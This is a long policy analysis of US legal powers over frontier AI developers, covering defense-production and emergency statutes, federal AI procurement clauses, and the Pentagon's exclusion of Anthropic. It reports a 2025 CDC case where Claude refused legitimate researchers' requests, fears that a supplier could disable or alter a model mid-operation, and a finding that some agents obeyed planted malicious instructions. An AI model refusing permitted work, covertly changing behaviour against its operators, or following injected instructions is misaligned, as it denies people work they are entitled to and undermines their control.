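The Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, and were due to end on 30 September 2026. At the start of that month Trump signed a stopgap funding law that extended a long list of expiring programmes, including defense production, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The funding lasts until 11 December 2026 at the latest. A Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft dated 2 August lists the Act's extension alongside others ending on 11 December, so it probably ends then too. In early December 2026 the government could therefore still issue orders under Title I, but perhaps only for a few more days. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another short extension of the funding law, with narrower extensions for other programmes attached, as one of the likelier outcomes.

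Three parts of Title VII never expire. They cover legal protection for companies that obey an order, voluntary agreements between companies, and the review of foreign investments.

A long renewal will be harder to get if Democrats distrust how this president uses the Act. When Hegseth made his threat, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Free-market critics object for other reasons. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes the Act as a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties have used to subsidize favored industries. In October the administration was still spending the Act's money on energy projects, including a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania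 to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the law behind most US sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, he may block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He can act within hours, without a prior vote in Congress.

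A president could use the Act to forbid a US developer from giving a Chinese company access to a model, but it is poorly suited to forcing the developer to give something to the US government. It allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only of property belonging to foreigners who took part. The Act also exempts "information or informational materials", an exemption Congress added to protect the trade in books and films. A developer would probably argue that this covers published weights, but no court has settled the question.

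Trump based his emergency tariffs on this same Act, and the Supreme Court struck down the core of them in early 2026. That decision should make it harder to argue that the Act's general wording grants a new power over American companies.

A less well-known law, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, allows actual seizure. The president may order goods for the armed forces from any plant able to make them. If the owner refuses, the president may take over the plant but must pay fair compensation. Congress wrote the law for factories that make articles and materials, however, and it covers only goods whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for military use. A commercial chatbot run from a data center meets neither condition.

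### Secrecy laws

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defense agencies examine patent applications. If an agency thinks publishing an invention would endanger national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The office reviews the order each year, and the inventor can claim compensation. An AI company can easily avoid this power by not applying for a patent. Developers treat weights as trade secrets and have no reason to describe them in an application. The Act could apply to a new training method that a company tried to patent, but the order would keep the method secret without requiring the company to hand over its copy.

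The Atomic Energy Act goes further. It defines all information about the design of nuclear weapons, and about the production and use of the special material they need, as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the rule applies as soon as someone has the idea, even a private citizen who has never seen a government file. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its writer had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so higher courts never ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

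A model that could reliably explain how to build a bomb might contain restricted data, in which case the Energy Department could demand changes, but the Act would not cover the rest of the model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but say Congress would have to authorize it. They also expect courts to treat such a scheme as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which US courts rarely permit. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, a law to keep weights secret would be easier to defend than one that stopped researchers from publishing their methods.

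### The steel seizure case

When no statute fits, a president might claim that the Constitution gives him the power anyway. The leading case began on 8 April 1952, when President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman believed a steel shortage would endanger American troops fighting in Korea. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer. He returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

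Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman had neither behind him. Judges now rely more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with the approval of Congress, express or implied. His power is then at its greatest, and a court will usually uphold the action.
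2. Congress has neither given nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends on circumstances.
3. The president acts against the will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives the matter to him alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category, because Congress had already passed laws for such disputes and Truman had not followed them.

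Which category an AI measure falls into depends on whether it is compulsory. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that Trump has taken control of the release of frontier models without explicit authority from Congress. If that is right, and a company refused to cooperate, the president would be in the second category at best. His executive order of 2 June 2026 expressly avoids the issue. It sets up a voluntary framework and rules out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). As long as every company agrees to take part, there is nobody to challenge the framework in court.

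### Paying for what the state takes

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". If the government has legal authority to take something, it can do so but must pay the owner, normally the fair market value. Courts base the amount on what the owner lost rather than what the government gained.

Even light control can count as a taking. In 1943 the government seized coal mines to prevent a strike, left the managers in place and flew its flag over the property. The Supreme Court ruled in 1951 that the government had taken the Pewee Coal Company's mine and owed the company $2,241.46 for losses caused by its wage order. Trade secrets also count as property. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) the court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing research data that a pesticide maker had given it under a promise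 of confidentiality. But it owed nothing for data the company submitted when the law already warned that officials might disclose or use it. The government may therefore be able to avoid paying for access to model weights if it makes that access a published condition of some benefit, such as a contract.

Pricing a frontier model would be difficult because nobody sells the weights of a leading closed model on an open market. If the government took the only copy, it would owe something close to the value of the business built on the model. If it took a second copy and the company kept trading, the company's lawyers would have to put a price on the lost licence fee and the greater risk of a leak.

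### The railways and the telephones

The United States has taken control of whole industries before. In late 1917 freight trains were jammed at the eastern ports, and the railways could not coordinate the traffic for the war in Europe. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December, under a 1916 law that let him do so in wartime. An act of March 1918 based each railway's compensation on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government ran the lines as one network, raised wages and lost more than a billion dollars. It returned the lines to their owners on 1 March 1920, after Congress had turned down a union-backed plan to keep them in public hands.

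The government controlled the telephones for less time than the railroads. Congress authorized control in July 1918, and the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, ran the system from August 1918 until the end of July 1919. The companies stayed privately owned, and most of their managers kept their jobs. Customers mainly noticed higher charges. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld federal control of both industries against states that wanted to set the rates themselves.

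These cases show that soft nationalization is older than the term. In both industries a statute authorized the president to act, so his position was much stronger than Truman's in 1952. A similar law today could put the AI laboratories under federal direction for a set period and guarantee their owners an income.

But the government could give back a railway with some wear and otherwise in much the same form. It could not really give back a model's weights, because officials would have had the chance to keep a copy. Railway workers also had few other employers to go to, whereas AI researchers could resign and join a rival, perhaps abroad. And Wilson wanted more trains to run, while a government worried about dangerous models would want fewer people to have access to them.

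### The atomic monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a state monopoly. From January 1947 a civilian commission owned all the fissionable material in the country and the plants that made it. Companies such as General Electric and Union Carbide operated some of the plants as contractors. Congress also banned patents on inventions useful only for nuclear weapons and cancelled existing ones, compensating the holders.

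The monopoly lasted in that form for less than eight years. Once other countries had the technology, strict secrecy no longer protected an American lead, and industry wanted to build power stations. In August 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which let private companies own reactors under a federal licence. The government kept title to the nuclear fuel for another ten years and still controls nuclear weapons.

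Congress faced a much easier problem in 1946 than it would with AI, although supporters of a state AI project like this precedent. The government had invented and paid for the technology, so there were hardly any private owners to compensate. Bombs also need uranium or plutonium, which are rare and hard to make, so a state could control the weapon by controlling the material. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, which hundreds of thousands of businesses use for harmless purposes. Knowledge of how to build AI is also unlikely to stay in a few places. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that states have always absorbed powerful weapons and expects them to try again with AI. But he also thinks that, without intervention, open models on ordinary computers will eventually pose the dangers of today's leading models.

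The nuclear licences of 1954 are a better comparison for AI than the government monopoly of 1946, because they let private companies own a dangerous technology under strict conditions. Like the monopoly, the licences required an act of Congress.

### If the president wants a copy of the weights

Suppose a developer keeps its best model on rented servers, sells access to it and does not want to hand over the weights. The president wants a copy on a classified government network. He can offer to buy one, and if the company agrees, there is no legal problem. If it refuses, his lawyers will look for a law that could force it to comply.

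Officials seeking a model's weights might start with an information demand under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, because it looks routine. A court would ask whether the government needed the weights to administer the Act or was using a reporting requirement to take the company's product. Officials could probably inspect how the company guards the weights, but it would be harder to persuade a judge that they could take them.

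If a company sells only access to its model and does not supply the weights to anyone, the default rule lets it reject a Title I priority order for the weights. But many developers put their models on servers owned by cloud companies, and the government could argue that they are already delivering copies to a customer. The developer would answer that the cloud company only stores the weights and may not use them as it likes. The Commerce Department could also try to remove the default rule by issuing a direction.

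An allocation order under the Defense Production Act is the president's best chance of obtaining a model's weights. The Act's definition of "materials" includes products and some technical information, so the weights might qualify. The court would then have to decide whether taking a copy counts as allocation. Allocation normally means dividing a limited supply, as with copper in 1951, and copying the weights doesn't reduce the supply for other customers. The government would stress the words "in such manner, upon such conditions", and the company would invoke the major questions doctrine. Neither side has a good precedent.

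The other statutes would help the president much less. IEEPA would apply only if a foreigner had an interest in the weights. Even if the company's overseas investors met that test, the law's confiscation clause does not cover an American firm that has taken no part in an attack. Neither the patent secrecy law nor the Atomic Energy Act would get him a copy of the weights on request. A secrecy order would depend on the company having filed a patent application, and the Atomic Energy Act would apply only if the weights contained nuclear weapons data.

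That leaves the president's own constitutional power, and the company has a strong argument from history against it. Title II of the original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition property for defense, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A company could argue that Congress considered this power and chose not to keep it, which would put the seizure in Jackson's third category. The government would answer that letting a law expire is not the same as forbidding something, and that the seizure belongs in the second category. In wartime, the government would also argue that the commander in chief needed the model, much as Truman argued about steel.

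Whatever the legal basis, the company would ask to be paid, and it would probably have to act fast. Rozenshtein reports Bullock's view that a company given a formal order under the Act would most likely comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. If the order covered model weights, a sensible company would go to court before handing them over, because a court can tell officials to delete a copy but can't be sure that they have.

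The president might also get his copy without using any of these laws. Baker argues that a power under the Act can give the government enough leverage just by being available, and a company that depends on federal contracts or export approvals has other reasons to give way.

### Proposals for securing the laboratories

The government needs less legal power to protect model weights from theft than to acquire them. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published by the law and policy site Just Security on 30 November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility and not leave it to the companies as a business decision. Their proposals are addressed to the president, so the limits on his powers matter as much here as they would in a seizure. He can spend money that Congress has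 approved, set terms for federal contracts, share intelligence and make agreements. But he needs a statute to order a private laboratory that does no government work to vet its staff or guard its buildings.

RAND identifies a weakness in the argument for leaving security to the companies. Some have made voluntary security commitments, but they also face competitive pressure, and a developer that spends months tightening its security may fall behind one that does not. The Defense Production Act offers a partial remedy because it provides for voluntary agreements that let competitors cooperate on defense needs with some protection from antitrust law. Trump used this provision for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI developers could use a similar agreement to share what they know about attempted thefts.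 The agreement would not depend on the December renewal, though no company would have to join.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to use the Pentagon's purchasing power instead. Their bill, S. 5601, would apply to companies with at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts that have spent $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use a model from a company that has. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that these contractors would have to describe how they vet staff and protect weights, recertify the information at least every 90 days, and report an acute national security risk within 72 hours. The bill relies on the government's ordinary right to choose its suppliers, so it avoids nearly all the legal problems of compulsion. But a developer that sold nothing to the Pentagon,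 directly or through another contractor, would not have to report anything, however valuable its weights.

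## What the US government demands of the AI it buys

In early 2026, two federal agencies moved to set terms for the AI the government buys, without waiting for Congress to pass a law like the Banks and Gillibrand bill. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, drafted a clause on where AI must come from and what the government may do with it. The Defense Department ordered its officials to add a term about use to every AI contract.

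Where a model was made and how the government may use it are separate matters. A Chinese open-weight model with a permissive licence would fail an origin rule, even though the licence would let the government do almost anything with it. A model trained in California would pass, but the Pentagon could still find it unacceptable if the company that built it forbids surveillance.

### Where the AI must come from

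The origin rule began as a preference. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI that directs agencies to maximize their use of AI products and services "developed and produced in the United States". OMB did not explain how much of the work must happen there. The Buy American rules for manufactured goods generally require domestic parts to make up a minimum share of the total cost of parts, currently 65 percent, but OMB gave no such measure for AI models.

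On 6 March 2026, GSA released a draft clause, 552.239-7001, that would turn the preference into a requirement. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would require contractors and their AI providers to use only "American AI Systems" and would ban any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". It defines "American AI Systems" in OMB's words, although Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the term as undefined. The definition settles few hard cases.

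OMB's definition depends on where a model is developed, while GSA's ban depends on who developed it. For example, a model that an American company develops at its Zurich laboratory fails the definition but might be allowed under the ban. A model that a French company develops at its Boston office meets the definition but is banned.

GSA also left "AI component" undefined. If the phrase includes software libraries, hardly any system would qualify. For example, scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, was developed largely at a French research institute. Contractors complained that the ban covered even open-source data and published research.

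The government has a serious reason to care where a model comes from, because a foreign state might force the supplier to hand over official data or quietly change the model so that it gives worse advice. GSA later asked for comments specifically on changes that could covertly affect government decisions while the contracting company stayed the same. The danger is greatest when a foreign company runs the model on its own servers. If an agency runs an open-weight model on American servers, the data stays there and the developer can't alter the copy, but the developer may already have trained bad behavior into it.

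Some evidence supports that last worry. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were far more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. That finding supports testing models and being wary of suppliers from hostile countries, but it does little to justify banning a French software library.

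### What the government may do with it

GSA's March draft gave the government a licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. The licence was irrevocable, so the seller could not withdraw it before then, even if an agency did something the seller's usage policy forbids.

The draft also barred the system from refusing to produce an output because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or its AI provider. GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. The rule would therefore have required a company to switch off any filter it had put in front of the model to enforce its own policy, but not to remove refusals the model had learned in training.

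If GSA's clause conflicted with the commercial terms of the contractor or of any company supplying it with AI, the clause would prevail. On each order, the agency and the contractor could agree to change the paragraphs on intellectual property, which included the licence and the rule on refusals. They could not change the origin rule this way, so on paper GSA was firmer about foreign components than about usage policies.

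Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) describes the draft as following the government's public break with Anthropic, which had refused similar terms from the Defense Department. Those terms came from a memorandum on the department's AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. He told officials to write standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

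The memorandum is an internal order that binds the officials who write contracts, and it affects a company only if the company signs one. Unlike GSA's draft, the instruction on contract language did not cover filters or refusals, so officials and companies had to settle them in each negotiation.

### How the June redraft differs

GSA first planned to change all the pre-negotiated contracts in its Multiple Award Schedule at once, adding the clause in late March or early April. After industry objected, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April, postponed the clause and published a rewritten version on 17 June. It held a listening session in July and took comments until 3 August.

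No final clause appears to exist as of early December 2026. The June notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), is officially a request for comments. It leaves open whether GSA will use formal rulemaking or a "deviation", a quicker process that lets an agency depart from the standard regulations. Until GSA chooses, a contractor must follow the terms of its own contract, and M-25-22 guides the agencies that write those contracts.

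The main industry responses to the June version came from three trade groups. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026) represents companies that sell commercial products to the government, ACT (*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology*, 2026) represents smaller software developers, and the Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) represents government contractors.

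| Subject | March draft | June redraft | Industry's view of the June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contracts for AI capabilities | Large language models that process government data, unless embedded in a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase | The Coalition: "embedded" may miss products that reach a model through an API |
| Origin | American AI only; foreign components banned | Contractors must "maximize" use of models under US control; incidental foreign components allowed | ACT: nobody can promise that a component carries no security risk |
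| Licence | Irrevocable, for any lawful purpose | Irrevocable, for the contract's own purposes | PSC welcomed the change |
| Precedence | Clause overrides sellers' terms | Kept | The Coalition: should cover only the protection of government data |
| Disclosure | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award | All models "used or made available", normally within 120 days of starting work | The Coalition: should cover only models actually used |
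| Supply chain | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | PSC: unworkable for open-weight developers |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Contractor must "ensure" compliance | ACT: the government's tests can stay secret until it moves to terminate |
| Cost of removing a biased system | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Same, after written notice and up to a cap | The Coalition: GSA left the cap blank and set no time to fix the fault |
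| Changes to individual orders | By agreement on many points | Only with the contracting officer's written authorization | Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, regret the lost flexibility |

GSA also added protections for sellers. A contractor keeps its existing proprietary material and underlying model, and does not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. GSA kept most of the March rules on data, including the ban on training models with government data.

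It is unclear whether the rule against refusals survived. Pullin and colleagues, of the law firm Jenner & Block, report that it was removed, but Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list it among the provisions that are largely unchanged. The Coalition went through the June version paragraph by paragraph and did not object to any such rule, which is indirect evidence that it was removed. Refusals could cause trouble even without the rule. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to keep a record of government queries that commercial models decline, because the neutrality rule may make a contractor answer for its provider's content policies.

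Dropping "any lawful Government purpose" was a real concession, though how much it limits agencies depends on each contract. The June licence would not let an agency that buys a tool for answering benefits questions use it for policing, but an agency could define the purpose of an order very broadly. The clause also does not clearly let a contractor look at government data to check that the agency is keeping within its licence, as ACT points out, so a seller might have no way to enforce the limits.

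### A small supplier with two models

Suppose a firm with 200 employees sells agencies a tool that sorts and summarizes claim files. The tool sends difficult files to an American company's frontier model through an API. The rest go to a cheaper foreign open-weight model, which the firm has fine-tuned, or trained further, on sample forms and runs on its own servers in Virginia. The agency is buying the tool for its AI, so the exemptions for incidental uses and common products probably don't apply.

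Under the March draft, the firm would have had 30 days from the award to disclose both models. It would also have had to report whether anyone had configured either model to comply with a foreign or commercial regulatory framework. The firm would have had to ask the American developer whether it had adjusted its model for European law, and the developer might not have replied. Under the June version, the firm would also have to name the companies in each supply chain role, and it might have to list the chatbot its sales staff use, if that counts as "made available" in performing the contract.

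The March draft would have forced the firm to remove the foreign model. Fine-tuning the model in Virginia would not have exempted it, because a non-US entity had developed the original. The firm could have repeated the fine-tuning on an American open-weight model, or sent every file through the API and paid by the token.

Under the June version, the answer depends partly on the foreign country. The redraft excludes core models from developers under the direction, influence or control of governments on a Commerce Department list of foreign adversaries, which includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A contractor would therefore almost certainly have to drop a Chinese base model. The drafting is unclear, though, because this exclusion belongs to a set of criteria that a contractor need only "maximize". ACT reads it as a prohibition, and a firm that wants to keep its contract would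 be wise to do the same.

It is less clear whether the firm could use a French base model. It would not meet the preference for models developed by a US-incorporated company, but that preference doesn't ban other models. The exception for incidental foreign components probably wouldn't apply, because the model would handle most of the files. The Coalition asked GSA how it would treat open-weight models with foreign contributors, and the firm would need an answer before bidding.

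The promises are harder to keep than the disclosures are to make. In March the firm would have had to license the whole tool for any lawful government purpose, but it has only the rights that the American developer's terms allow. If the agency used the tool for something the developer prohibits, the developer could cut off the firm's access, which would put the firm in breach of its government contract. The precedence rule does not solve this, because the developer never signed that contract.

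The June version reduces this conflict by narrowing the licence, but the firm must still exercise due diligence over its suppliers. It can either pass the relevant duties on to them or get a signed statement that they have met the requirements. According to the Coalition, the large providers sell on standard terms and neither accept these duties nor sign such statements. The Coalition suggests that GSA itself negotiate with the frontier companies and publish a list of those it accepts. That seems sensible, since GSA has far more bargaining power than a firm of 200 people. But a list could not help with an open-weight model, whose developer published it "as is" and may not know the firm exists.

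The firm would also have to promise political neutrality, following Trump's July 2025 order against buying ideologically biased models. The June draft forbids contractors from deliberately introducing partisan judgments, including through their choice of training data. The firm can vouch for its own sample forms, but it can't know why another developer chose particular books or websites.

The timing of the fine-tuning also matters, because both drafts give the government ownership of models customized for it under a contract and bar the seller from reusing them without permission. If the firm replaces its foreign model after signing and tunes the replacement for the agency, it could lose the right to sell that version to anyone else. It would do better to finish the work before signing, at its own expense.

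### An American company with foreign owners and staff

A frontier developer might be incorporated in Delaware and have its laboratory in San Francisco, while a Gulf sovereign wealth fund owns 15 percent of it and half of its engineers were born abroad, some of them in China. The example is realistic, since Gulf funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

The developer's models count as American under OMB's definition, which has no test of ownership or nationality. The developer would probably have qualified under the March draft too, because a 15 percent shareholder does not normally control a company. But GSA set no threshold, and a contracting officer might worry if the fund also had a board seat or a veto. The Defense Department's rules for companies that do secret work are more precise. Those companies must report foreign holdings of 5 percent or more, and officials can then require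 safeguards, such as limiting a foreign owner's access to sensitive work.

The June criteria cover incorporation, jurisdiction and foreign compulsion. The company meets the incorporation requirement, and no Gulf monarchy is on the list of adversaries. A Chinese fund holding the same 15 percent would be a bigger problem, because "influence" is much easier to establish than control.

The engineers' birthplaces should not matter under any of these tests. When an employee helps train a model, the company is the developer, and an engineer who has become a US citizen has the same legal status as one born in the country. ACT is less confident, particularly about open-source contributors around the world. It argues that a firm cannot investigate whether each of them is subject to foreign influence, and notes that a Top Secret background check costs $5,410 per person. GSA's draft refers to "entities",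 which usually means organizations, so ACT's reading is probably too broad for ordinary staff. A nervous contractor might still avoid hiring Chinese-born engineers, although federal law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin.

Google is a more awkward case than the imaginary developer because, although it is American by any ordinary standard, its AI division, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. If "developed and produced in the United States" is read literally, the Gemini models might not qualify. The June version suits Google better because it depends on which company develops and runs the model, but work done by a British subsidiary could still raise a question.

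The criterion on foreign compulsion requires that no foreign government be able to compel disclosure of operational details that could compromise the model. This could exclude every developer that sells in Europe, because the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents about general-purpose models, including American ones. GSA presumably did not mean to exclude the whole American industry, so it would have to read the criterion loosely or rewrite it.

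### What the defense suppliers accepted

The Defense Department was already a customer of the leading developers when Hegseth signed his memorandum. In July 2025 it had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. All but Anthropic accepted the new term on use, though on somewhat different conditions.

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work at the end of February 2026 and published parts of the contract. The published terms let the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons on its own where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the department added in early March that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The addition covers tracking people with personal data bought from commercial sellers, and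 so addresses the data broker loophole. OpenAI said the department had also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further agreement to use the service.

OpenAI also kept some practical control. Its models run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances remain involved. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when it was signed, even if the government later loosens them. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, noted that the published parts do not give OpenAI a free-standing right to prohibit lawful uses. OpenAI has not released the whole contract, so outsiders can't tell how a dispute over these terms would end.

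xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, according to Axios, and has published no terms. Google followed in late April. Press reports of its agreement describe permission for any lawful government purpose, along with a statement that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The reports add that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help the government to adjust its safety settings. If they are accurate, Google's statement on surveillance and weapons records what both sides intend, and its commitment on safety settings goes further than anything OpenAI has made public.

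On 1 May the department announced agreements with a larger group of companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The group included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the start-up Reflection AI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. With so many suppliers, each company had less reason to expect that refusing would change the terms.

Officials defend the demand by saying that the law already governs surveillance and the use of force, and that a private company should not add its own rules. Hegseth compared AI with aircraft, since Boeing does not tell the air force where it may fly the planes it sells. Officials also argue that commanders need to know in advance what a system will do. An officer can't stop during an operation to ask whether the supplier accepts a request, and a usage policy that the company can rewrite at any time is hard to plan around.

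The point about predictability is the stronger of the two, but it supports fixed terms more than having no limits. A contract that listed a few prohibited uses and barred the supplier from adding to them would also be predictable for commanders. The comparison with aircraft fits a model that the military runs on its own machines better than it fits a cloud service, which the supplier keeps operating and where it can see some of what people do. OpenAI has said it could end its contract if the government broke the terms, a remedy that GSA's irrevocable licence seems designed to limit.

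## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings

After Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" term, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, excluded the company as a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts, winning in San Francisco on 27 August 2026 and losing in Washington on 25 September. The loss matters more in practice because it lets the department keep Claude out of defense contracts.

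### The negotiation and the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin set out the uncontested facts of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which is the fullest public account. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

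Defense users already had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing these limits there.

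In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to drop every limit. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. From 4 December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

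Both arguments could stop applying, since models may become more reliable and Congress may update the law. But under Anthropic's terms, Anthropic would decide when that had happened. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose, and better technology would not remove that objection. The department could therefore fairly doubt that the limits were temporary.

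On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

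Lin later found these threats inconsistent, because invoking the Act would imply that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation would imply that it was a danger. The department could answer that either step would end a supplier's control over military work, the first by overriding the supplier's limits and the second by removing the supplier. That answer makes sense if the department was worried about the limits, but it does not fit well with the fear of sabotage that the department cited a few days later, because nobody would force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the product.

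Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on his social media platform telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted an order on X. He directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. He also declared that nobody who did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with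 Anthropic".

The ban on commercial activity was the most dangerous part for Anthropic. Read literally, it would have stopped any cloud provider with a defense contract from renting servers to the company, and any defense manufacturer from using Claude to write its advertising.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. GSA removed Anthropic's models from USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury stopped using Claude the following week, and the agency that looks after nuclear warheads told its teams to pause work that relied on it. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, unsure what the orders meant for them.

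On 3 March, after the announcements, Hegseth signed formal determinations against Anthropic under two statutes. The company received them on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered defense offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the restriction into current and future contracts.

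### What the department feared

Michael had set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI model is a black box that its supplier can manipulate, and the supplier trains every new version.
2. Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law and wanted a role in approving operations.
3. Anthropic might therefore disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its limits.
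4. American troops could die if a system they relied on failed in the middle of a mission.
5. The department therefore cannot depend on Anthropic, whether it buys from the company directly or gets Claude inside another contractor's product.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, has said that it does not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibits, in a statement on surveillance and autonomous weapons quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the two sides were arguing less about any planned use than about who should decide which uses to allow.

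Michael gave some evidence that Anthropic might interfere. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but requiring an officer to call for permission in the middle of an operation would in practice give the company a veto. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department before the February orders that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

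The government also cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude refused some of the researchers' requests. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence of bad faith, but it shows that limits trained into a model can interfere with legitimate government work.

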